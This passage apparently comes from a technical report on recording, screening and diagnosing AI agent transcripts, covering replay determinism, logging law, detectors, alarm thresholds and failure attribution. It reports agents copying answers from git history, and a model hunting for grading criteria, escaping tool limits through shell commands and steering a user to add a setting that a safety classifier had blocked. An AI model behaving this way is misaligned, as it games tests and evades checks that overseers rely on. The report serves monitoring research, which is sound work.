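Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. This can change the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, which matters because computers round as they go. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from the left gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

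These differences are tiny in a real model and matter only when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. But once one run produces a different word, everything after it can change. In an agent, that word may lead to a different click and a different page.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between runs to changing batches, not to parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been the usual explanation. All 1,000 runs gave the same completion when they used batch-invariant kernels, which are versions of the basic numerical routines whose result for one request does not depend on the others in the batch. The fix works only while the hardware and software stay the same, so an operator also has to record the GPU type and software versions.

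Where the provider does not offer such kernels, Mahale recommends replaying the call unchanged to measure how much the results vary, and ignoring any effect smaller than that variation. For example, if the action changes in 4 of 100 unaltered replays and in 5 of 100 replays with one sentence deleted, the difference is no evidence that the sentence mattered.

An analyst can avoid most of the problem by feeding in the recorded output, because the model then cannot generate different text. The recomputed activations may still differ slightly from the originals, which should matter mainly when a probe's score is very close to its threshold.

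### Who can reopen a call

The developer of a closed model has the weights and can see the hidden prompts and reasoning, so the developer can reopen any call for which it kept the tokens and the model version used.

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines are in almost the same position, and can also control the batches. If a hosting company runs the model, they can still download the weights and recompute a call, but they need to know whether the host added anything to the prompt or quantised the model (stored its weights with fewer digits to save memory).

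A company that builds its agent on a closed model has its own prompts and the tool results. It can send the same request many times, as long as the provider still offers that model version, and count how the answers vary. It can't read the activations unless the provider gives it access.

An outside investigator with only a transcript can search the text and compare what the agent wrote with what the tools returned. They could also run the transcript through an open-weight model and read its activations, but those would reflect how that model processes the text and would be weak evidence about why the original model acted as it did.

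### Mahale's traceability requirements

Mahale sets out twelve requirements for the records of agents that make regulated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The requirements are based on what statistical methods need to estimate how much each step contributed to the outcome, and they form three cumulative levels. At the first, an investigator can reconstruct the order of events. At the second, they can rerun one step with a different action while holding the rest of the episode's randomness fixed. At the third, the resulting explanation should hold up when someone disputes it.

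| Level | Requirement | Contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | An episode identifier, the order of the steps, and which step's output each one used |
| 1 | R2 | The type of each step, such as model call, tool call or memory read |
| 1 | R3 | The input and output of each step, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the content kept elsewhere |
| 1 | R4 | The rule that produces the final decision, with no model call in it |
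| 2 | R5 | The key behind every random draw |
| 2 | R6 | The probabilities from which the model's output was drawn |
| 2 | R7 | The model version, quantisation, software and hardware |
| 2 | R8 | For each tool, whether it is safe to run again |
| 2 | R9 | The outside information each tool read, and when |
| 3 | R10 | The same retention period for logs as for technical documentation |
| 3 | R11 | One party responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier that links the parts |
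| 3 | R12 | The direction of every estimated effect, and the number of cases in which a ratio of effects had no meaning |

R1, R2, R4, R7, R8 and R12 need only small additions to the log. R3 and R9 need more resources as the amount of text grows. R5 adds no overhead if engineers design it in from the start, but they can't add it afterwards. R10 and R11 depend on policy, and a company cannot meet R11 alone if other companies run parts of the system.

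R6 needs the most storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, the full distribution takes 200 kilobytes for each output token, or 20 gigabytes for the 100,000 output tokens of the long episode. Mahale would accept a sufficient summary instead, and says that the estimates can still be made without R6, but less precisely.

No provider has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale describes its costs as reasoned rather than measured. R4 would exclude many agents, since a language model often judges whether the task succeeded. The list is also incomplete for analysing internals, because it doesn't require anyone to keep the weights, and an operator could meet R3 by saving messages instead of the exact tokens.

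### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation.

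Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For those systems, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Mahale points out that a credit-scoring agent has no such minimum, so its provider decides how much detail to log. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and R10 addresses this mismatch.

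These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A separate right to an explanation, in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. Someone refused credit on the basis of a high-risk system's output can already ask the lender what role the system played. But as Mahale argues, for about sixteen months the Act will not require anyone to keep the logs that could support the answer.

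## Scanning large sets of transcripts for the few worth examining

An operator that keeps complete records soon has more than anyone can read. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the log of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Anthropic's 2026 incident investigation covered 481 million transcripts. The first stage of the search has to use little enough compute to run on every transcript. It can raise many false alarms, as long as the next stage has the capacity to check them.

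| Detector | What it reads | Added cost per token | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Span fields such as errors, times and tool names | Almost nothing | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Language-model reviewer | The text of the transcript | One reading by the reviewer model | Behaviour that looks routine |
| Clustering | The text of each action and its result | One reading by a model that summarises | Behaviour that occurs in a single run |
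| Probe or feature threshold | Activations at one or a few layers | One short calculation, if it runs during the call | Concepts for which nobody built a detector |

### Fixed rules over logs

Checking actions against action lists is a fixed rule, and it would catch the made-up search box in the CarMax episode. Other rules need only the fields of a span. *TrajectoryDB*, a 2026 proposal for a database of agent records, lists retries, rate-limit events, timeouts and error codes as signals for diagnosing failures. An operator can also search for agents that repeat a call with the same arguments or use a tool they don't normally need. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for studying long agent evaluations. Its "structural" scanners extract token use and tool-call counts for each model turn without calling a model.

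Simple counts from the log can help detect runs that have gone wrong. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 2,183 runs by web agents built on five different models. At each step they computed 31 counts, rates and yes-or-no indicators from the log, covering behaviour such as loops, repeated actions and failed commands. From these, a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) estimated whether the run had already gone wrong. Its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, depending on the model and the benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen relevant item above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels came from another language model, which picked the step where a run went wrong. In a check of 150 runs, its choice was within one step of a person's 80 per cent of the time.

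Pan and colleagues also asked the agent several times at each step what it intended to do, and measured how much its answers agreed. This agreement measure requires extra model calls, and alone it generally did worse than the counts. Adding it to the counts helped on one benchmark but gave no consistent gain on the other.

Rules can also pick out successful runs worth examining. *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding agents' runs from 0 to 100 to find those that passed by luck. It compares each run with a map of the states expected for the task and lowers the score for backtracking and blind retries.

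Rules work badly when the same behaviour can be worded in many ways. In a case study in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), agents scored unexpectedly low on a hacking test, partly because some refused to carry out key steps. Different models refused in different words, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword to search for.

### Language models as reviewers

A language-model reviewer receives a transcript with written criteria and returns a label or a score. In the episode of 200 calls, whose history grew to 400,000 tokens, the reviewer reads those 400,000 tokens once. If the agent's servers reuse their work on earlier text, the agent's model processes about the same number, so a reviewer of similar size roughly doubles the computing bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the same estimate for monitoring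 all of a model's traffic with a comparably capable model.

Operators reduce the cost of review by using smaller reviewer models and shorter inputs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults on a cloud platform and runs hundreds of episodes a day, each with several dozen steps. Small open-weight models reviewed every episode within the budget. The developers were still checking how well different reviewers' scores agreed, so the paper shows that reviewing every episode is affordable, but not how accurate the reviews are. Transect sends its reviewers length-limited digests, which saves tokens but may leave out the passage that matters.

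Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested reviewers against human labels. They wrote criteria for four flaws that can invalidate a test of agents: the agent can reach the answer, the tools are broken, the answer is easy to guess, or the instructions leave the answer's format unclear. People graded 742 transcripts not used to tune the reviewers. The sample contained extra flagged transcripts, so Mohl and colleagues weighted the results to represent the whole test set. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, with precision calculated from recall and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall).

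| Flaw | Recall | Sound transcripts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 61% |
| Answer within reach | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Answer format unclear | 25% | 3% | 38% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% |

The reviewer raised fewer false alarms about broken tools than about guessable tasks, but its precision was much lower for broken tools. Judging from the figures, about 19 per cent of transcripts showed a guessable task and only 3 per cent a broken tool, so false alarms about tools outnumbered the real cases. These estimates are rough because there were few confirmed cases. The graders could also see the reviewers' output, which may have increased agreement between them.

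Some false alarms came from missing context. CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, leaves software packages uninstalled on purpose, but the reviewers reported this as a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 17 per cent of the broken tools. Combining the two models let Mohl and colleagues choose which errors to accept. For answers within reach, flagging a transcript when either model reported a problem found 75 per cent of the affected transcripts and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound ones. A stricter rule, rounding down the average of the two grades, found 39 per cent and wrongly flagged 4 per cent. The first option suits triage if another stage follows.

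### Clustering actions to find unfamiliar behaviour

Reviewers are less reliable when nobody has told them what to look for. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents ran "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the correct fix from the history. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after they showed it a report describing the exploit.

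Hodoscope, their tool, looks for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of runs compared with others. Its user might compare several models on one benchmark, or one model under different conditions. A language model first reduces each action to two short lines saying what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of files and projects. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, so that similar summaries lie close together, and the software projects the vectors onto a flat map. For group g and any point p on the map, it calculates

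Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − the average of f_h(p) over all other groups h,

where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. A large positive value marks something that group g does and the others rarely do. The tool then suggests an order for reading the actions, favouring points with high values that lie far from those already chosen. A person decides whether the behaviour is a problem.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on more than 63,000 actions. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, they found that the original code was still in the project's history. After the maintainers removed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent. In tests on three benchmarks, a reader following Hodoscope's order would reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour at the 1st, 3rd and 4th action on average, compared with the 6th, 29th and 91st in random order.

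These behaviours were fairly common. In the case that took 91 random readings, misbehaviour made up 1.1 per cent of the actions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster, and that the method loses its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. The method also needs a model to read every action and its result, so its computing needs are closer to a reviewer's than to a rule's.

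Clusters can supply examples for a reviewer's instructions. Adding six examples raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 0.62 to 0.68. But at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86 to 58 per cent, possibly because the examples narrowed its search.

### Probes and feature thresholds

A linear probe needs one multiplication per token for each number in the activation, so a model whose activations have 8,192 numbers needs 8,192 multiplications per token. A reviewer model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. The probe saves this much only if it runs during the original call, when the activations already exist. An analyst who thinks of a new probe afterwards has to run the model over the stored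 tokens again, which takes about as much compute as running a reviewer of the same size.

A feature threshold works in the same way, except that the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher has to find the feature for a concept but doesn't have to train a probe for it. *GateWatch* (2026) combines selected features into readable rules and runs them alongside the model. Its stress test ran 1,000 rules at once. The best ordinary probe was more accurate, but it didn't show why it had raised an alarm.

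A detector that scores each token in an agent's transcript has to combine thousands of scores into one. Kramár and colleagues tested ways of doing this on requests for help with cyber-attacks, some of them hidden in prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts. Another probe, which took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3 per cent of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts. Taking maxima can also cause many false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. One design that added up several single-token maxima wrongly flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

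These were users' prompts, but the same choice arises with agent episodes. *TRACER* (2026) compared four ways to combine uncertainty scores from the steps of an interaction, and the evidence favoured taking the maximum. Agents' breakdowns tended to show up as a few sharp spikes, and adding or multiplying the scores diluted the spikes.

### The Mythos Preview pipeline

Anthropic used feature thresholds to search transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, as described in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds through the model. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts to identify features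 for these concepts, and the researchers added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

The researchers sampled transcripts periodically during the later part of training and recorded each feature's highest activation on each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed clusters where a feature activated for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a dishonest character. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying clusters themselves.

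In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the application finder and ran shell commands through it. Features for "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" activated while it did so. In a third, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature activated while it considered doing this.

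The first two episodes would be easy to describe in a rule once somebody had seen them. The third is harder, because emptying the files was a valid solution and no error pointed to it. The card's account of the pipeline, however, gives selected examples and no recall or precision, so it shows that feature thresholds can find such episodes but not how many they miss.

A 99th-percentile cutoff on each feature can also flag many transcripts in total. If 20 features each flagged 1 per cent of transcripts independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The real features probably overlap, so the share would be lower, but the clustering stage would still have many transcripts to remove.

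### Two stages and 10 million calls

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute passes the calls it flags to one that uses more. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 paper, claims to be the first work to combine activation probes with language-model monitors in this way. Suppose an operator has 10 million calls, of which 100 are relevant. A probe with a recall of 0.9 that flags 2 per cent of all calls passes on 200,000, including 90 of the relevant ones. If the second detector has a recall of 0.8 and the two err independently, it finds 0.8 × 90 = 72 relevant calls.

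The reviewer alone would find 80, but it would have to read all 10 million calls. If a probe uses one ten-thousandth as much compute per call, running it on every call takes as much compute as 1,000 reviews. The cascade then uses as much compute as 201,000 reviews, about 2 per cent of what the reviewer alone would need, and finds 90 per cent as many.

The detectors may not err independently. If the probe passes all 20 of the relevant calls that the reviewer would miss to the reviewer, along with 70 others, the cascade finds only those 70. If the reviewer would also have missed all ten of the relevant calls that the probe misses, the cascade finds 80. The second case is better for this cascade, but both detectors then miss the same ten calls, so no way of combining the two would recover them.

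Precision is low throughout. Only 90 of the 200,000 calls that the probe flags are relevant, about one in 2,200. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share π of relevant calls, precision is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Here is the same probe, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, applied to sets of calls with different shares of relevant calls.

| Share of calls that are relevant | Precision |
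|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.001% (100 in 10 million) | 0.045% |

A reviewer that wrongly flags 1 per cent of irrelevant calls would add about 2,000 false alarms to the 72 correct flags. At 11 per cent, GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate on broken tools, it would add 22,000. An analyst with time to check 50 flagged calls at random would then have about one chance in six of seeing a relevant one, so the reviewer has to rank the calls as well as flag them.

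A false-alarm rate measured per call also understates the share of episodes that get flagged. If each episode has 200 calls and false alarms are independent, a rate of 2 per cent per call produces at least one flagged call in 98 per cent of episodes (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the same point about live monitoring, where a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per opportunity becomes 40 per cent over ten independent opportunities. In practice false alarms tend to cluster in the same episodes, so the actual share is lower, but an operator whose analysts read whole episodes should still set the threshold by episode.

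### Setting thresholds under a fixed budget

When relevant calls are rare, an operator doesn't need labelled calls to keep the number flagged within what a reviewer can read. If the reviewer can read 200,000 of 10 million calls, the operator scores a large random sample and sets the threshold at the score that 2 per cent of the sample exceeds. Almost all the sampled calls are irrelevant, so the share flagged nearly equals the false-alarm rate. Measuring recall is harder because it requires a set of calls already known to be relevant.

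A small sample can't support a strict threshold. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m irrelevant episodes. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold were α, the chance that none of the m episodes exceeded it would be (1 − α)^m. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below α, the operator needs (1 − α)^m to be at most 0.05. Gao calculates that this takes 59 independent episodes for a rate of 5 per cent. The same formula gives 149 for 2 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. In one of Gao's tests, on browser agents, only 23 groups of safe runs were available, so the procedure set no threshold.

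Even a well-supported threshold can fail when the traffic changes. Gao set thresholds for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate on AgentDojo, a test with hostile instructions planted in the results of an agent's tools. On new cases, the rate was between 18.7 and 20 per cent. An operator therefore has to keep checking the share of transcripts flagged and reset the threshold when that share drifts.

The operator can also decide where extra money would help most. If doubling the first stage's flagged share to 4 per cent raised its recall from 0.9 to 0.95, the cascade would find 76 relevant calls instead of 72, but it would require another 200,000 reviews. Raising the reviewer's recall from 0.8 to 0.9 instead would find 81 with the original number of reviews.

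When several detectors flag calls, the best review order ranks each call by how much more likely its combination of scores is among relevant calls than among irrelevant ones. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Suppose a log rule flags 30 per cent of relevant calls and 1 per cent of the others, and its errors are independent of the probe's. The calls flagged by both detectors would then include 27 of the 100 relevant calls and about 2,000 irrelevant ones. Reviewing these first would reach more than a quarter of the relevant calls with 1 per cent of the review budget.

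Other rules for passing calls to a reviewer use two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and consult a language model in between. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. For triage, the upper threshold saves little work, because few calls score that high and an analyst will want to see them anyway.

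A reviewer cannot always help with the cases a probe is most uncertain about. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained a second probe to predict how much the reviewer's answer would improve on the first probe's. They then set its threshold on separate data so that, with 90 per cent confidence, the share of inputs sent to the reviewer stayed within a set limit. With a limit of 35 per cent, this raised AUROC by 4 points compared with sending the most uncertain inputs. When the reviewer was weaker than the probe, replacing the probe's score with the reviewer's often made the result worse. Half the inputs in their datasets were relevant and the smallest limit was 5 per cent, so it is unclear how much the method would help when only one call in 100,000 is relevant.

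### Should internal signals choose the calls?

The argument for choosing calls by internal signals is that a model may represent something it doesn't write. In an example Anthropic gives from Mythos Preview, a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting in a script, and the model then wrote a plan to have the user add the setting at launch. Features for secrecy and evasion activated, although the text mentioned neither. Zhong and colleagues cite a related worry from research at OpenAI, that training a model not to write incriminating reasoning may remove the intent from the text but not from the behaviour.

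Gao, by contrast, argues mathematically that a perfect reader with the model's whole input would never need a probe. A model computes its activations A from its input O by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the whole input could in principle recompute them. Activations therefore add no information about an outcome Y once the input is known, which is written I(Y; A | O) = 0 in information theory. But real reviewers are far from perfect, and the logs may omit hidden instructions or reasoning that the model processed, so the result doesn't settle which detector an operator should use.

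In experiments so far, internal signals have helped more on single prompts than on agents. In Gao's test on high-stakes user requests, with thresholds set for 5 per cent false alarms, a detector that used only words caught 38 per cent of the high-stakes requests, and adding activations raised this to 64 per cent. In a test on predicting refusals, adding activations raised the figure from 61 to 72 per cent. There was no such gain on AgentDojo, where the detectors had to predict whether an agent would carry out planted instructions. At the 5 per cent setting, the text-based detector and the main activation probe each caught two of 38 cases, and the two combined caught one. Another probe, which averaged activations over the whole input, caught none despite an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but an operator who can review only a few transcripts uses only the top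 of it.

Pan and colleagues also found that counts from the log matched or beat the strongest rival detector they tested in 24 of 30 comparisons, once they had added the repeated questions. But the rival detectors used models' token probabilities or stated confidence, not activations. The results are therefore evidence that logs are very useful for detection, but they provide little evidence about probes.

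For now, cost is the better reason to use internal signals to select calls for review. A developer that runs its own model can score every token with hundreds of probes for much less than one reviewer would cost, then have reviewers discard false alarms from stories and quoted text. The secrecy example also needed review, because Anthropic's other measurements indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The features had detected that the model was getting round a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

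## Finding the step that decided an episode's outcome

A flagged episode may contain hundreds of calls, and an analyst can look inside only a few of them. Failure attribution narrows the choice to the step most responsible for a bad outcome. Researchers either have a language model read the log and name a step, or rerun the agent from a chosen step to see whether the outcome changes. Having a model read the log takes far less computing, but on long logs even the best methods name the wrong step more often than the right one. Rerunning the agent directly tests whether a step caused the outcome, but the result depends on which parts of the episode the analyst holds fixed.

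### Two definitions of the decisive step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, state the most common definition formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if episode τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ̃_t be the episode that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. The decisive step is

t* = min { t : Z(τ̃_t) = 0 },

which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

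In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 6, and a second agent meant to catch such errors lets it through at step 8. Correcting step 6 would have made the episode succeed, so the formula selects step 6. Chen and colleagues would select step 8, because the system could still recover until then.

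The definitions also pick out different steps in the CarMax search. Clicking "Shop" at step 2 would probably have led to the right cars, so step 2 is the earliest decisive error. But the failed attempt left the agent on the same home page with "Shop" still on the list. If the harness set no limit on steps, the agent could still have clicked "Shop" at any time before answering, and failure became inevitable only with the final answer at step 5. With a limit of five steps, failure became inevitable at step 3, because the agent needed steps 3, 4 and 5 to click "Shop", find a car and answer.

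Some researchers judge candidate errors by their role in the failure rather than their order. In an example from *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the method selects a cabin policy violation at step 25 rather than an earlier financial error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead uses episodes of 20 to 200 steps in which people marked the first mistake.

Even experts who share a definition label episodes differently. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Annotators rarely run the experiment that the formula describes. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the labels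 in the best-known benchmark rest on expert judgement, not replays.

### Three ways of reading a log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced that benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed episodes from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled systems and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Agent-level accuracy is the share of episodes in which a method names the responsible agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step.

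The 2025 paper compared three ways of prompting a language model. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives the log in order and judges at each step whether the mistake has just occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half and repeats the process until one step remains.

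Both methods have weaknesses on long logs. A step-by-step reader cannot see whether the agent later corrected an error, and one false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct steps, it has only a 14 per cent chance of reaching step 100 (0.98⁹⁹). Binary search fails if any choice is wrong. An episode of 200 steps takes about eight halvings, so a reader that picks the correct half 90 per cent of the time finds the step in only 43 per cent of cases (0.9⁸).

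The methods also differ in how many tokens they process. In the earlier example of 200 calls and 400,000 tokens, all-at-once reading processes the log once. Binary search processes 400,000 tokens, then 200,000, then 100,000 and so on, for a total of just under 800,000. A step-by-step reader that starts again from the beginning each time could process up to 40 million.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 result in which the best methods named the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent, while some methods did worse than chance. Mahale cautions that the headline accuracy is an average over four test conditions. The table gives separate results for long and short logs, using figures that Liao and colleagues compiled for methods that do not receive the correct answer to the task. It includes three methods from 2026, described below.

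| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| All at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Step by step | 34% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| Binary search | 36% | 7% | 30% | 17% |
| SDBL | 69% | 28% | 63% | 40% |
| CHIEF | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

On short logs, all three 2025 methods found the exact step less often than random guessing would. On long logs they did slightly better than chance, but their accuracy fell as the logs grew and was close to zero for all three on the longest logs.

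### Narrowing the log first

The newer methods split the task into parts. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SDBL as narrowing the range of candidate steps before looking for the exact one.

CHIEF, a method from Wang and colleagues, turns the log into a graph. A language model divides the episode into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar tasks as a guide, and checks the division against the log. It then records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps where one used another's output. It also describes what success would have looked like for each subtask.

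The search works backwards through the subtasks. Where a subtask's result does not match its description, the model checks the agents involved and then their steps. A final stage separates causes from symptoms. If a faulty step received correct inputs, the model treats that step as the cause, but if the inputs were already wrong, the search moves to earlier steps. When agents are stuck in a loop, the model attributes the failure to the planner if it kept repeating the same instruction, or to the agent carrying out the instructions if the planner kept trying new ones. The model discards errors that the system later corrected.

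The graph needs those checks to be useful. In a test where the model also received the correct answer to the task, the graph alone raised step-level accuracy on long logs from 5 to 19 per cent but lowered agent-level accuracy from 50 to 38 per cent. The full method reached 29 per cent at step level and 78 per cent at agent level. CHIEF's worked solutions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied the tasks in Who&When. Wang and colleagues exclude the solution to the task under test, but CHIEF may still do worse on kinds of task that have no library of worked solutions.

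Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the information that step relied on. A language model then follows the same path forward and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops without progress. The two searches together produce at most four candidates, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Without the backward trace, step-level accuracy on long logs fell from 33 to 2 per cent.

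The differences between the leading methods are small. EMFA's lead of 3.45 points over CHIEF on the long logs is a difference of two logs out of 58. The published scores also come from different underlying models, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of a gap is due to the method. When Liao and colleagues divided the long logs by length, each group had only 9 to 11 logs, so one answer could move a group's score by about 10 points.

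A very long log may not fit into a model's input, so some systems let the model read and search it in parts. *SAFARI*, a 2026 framework, gives the model tools for this and a short-term memory that lasts between searches. The model in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) can open a single step or a range of steps, run a text search that returns up to 20 matches, and build a graph of the episode as it goes. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) argues that older benchmarks hide the need for search because their episodes are short enough for a first reading to cover most of the evidence. In a long episode, the system has to test several explanations and rule some out.

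An incomplete log can make it impossible to identify the step that caused a failure. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases cannot be attributed reliably, because the logs record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with complete inputs. A language model that could navigate these logs and had the correct answer to the task found the exact step in 30 per cent of cases. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it did so in 17 per cent.

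### Injected failures and short lists

Trained models do much better on some benchmarks. On Jiang and colleagues' main test set, their model, ASCon, found the exact step in 63 per cent of episodes, compared with 21 per cent for all-at-once prompting and 31 per cent for SDBL. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 91 per cent on another benchmark with a simple statistical ranker, which compares the words and word fragments in each step with those in the episode's other steps.

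The second benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, makes failures artificially. Its developers replay a successful episode exactly up to some point, then inject an error, so they know which step is to blame. But injected errors don't closely resemble natural ones. Always blaming the last step would be right for 49 per cent of the injected failures but only 2 per cent of the natural ones. Duan and colleagues' ranker was also right for 49 per cent of the injected failures when tested on types of agent it had not seen in training. On TraceElephant, the ranker found 27 per cent of the decisive steps and ASCon 19 per cent, even after training on other episodes from the same benchmark.

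In a staged search, a short list of candidate steps is more useful than a single guess. On 126 natural failures averaging about nine steps, the ranker's first choice was right in 37 per cent of cases, but its top three included the right step in 78 per cent, as against the 35 per cent expected for three steps chosen at random. If an analyst can rerun the agent from each of the three steps, the log reader doesn't need to choose between them.

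### Probing the model that reads the log

A language model may hold more information about the failing step than its answer contains. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), using seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each Who&When log through a model and collected the model's activations at the last token of every step. On the training logs, they fitted a linear probe to separate the failing step from the rest. For a new log, they scored every step with the probe and picked the one with the highest score as the failing step.

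The probes beat the models' own answers in all 14 combinations of model and log type. The table gives the range across the seven models, using the best of three prompting methods for each.

| Step-level accuracy | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompting method | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Zheng and colleagues designed an intervention, grafting, to make the model use this information in its answer. They first identified the attention heads that attended most to the failing step, and other heads that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On a new log, they select a step by a vote across the first group, then add a signal for that step to the output of the second group. Grafting improved on the best prompting method in all 14 combinations, which suggests that at least some of the information was present but unused.

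The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. Choosing the attention heads also required labels. Part of the gap may therefore come from training on the benchmark, including any patterns in where its failures tend to occur, rather than from knowledge missing from the model's answers.

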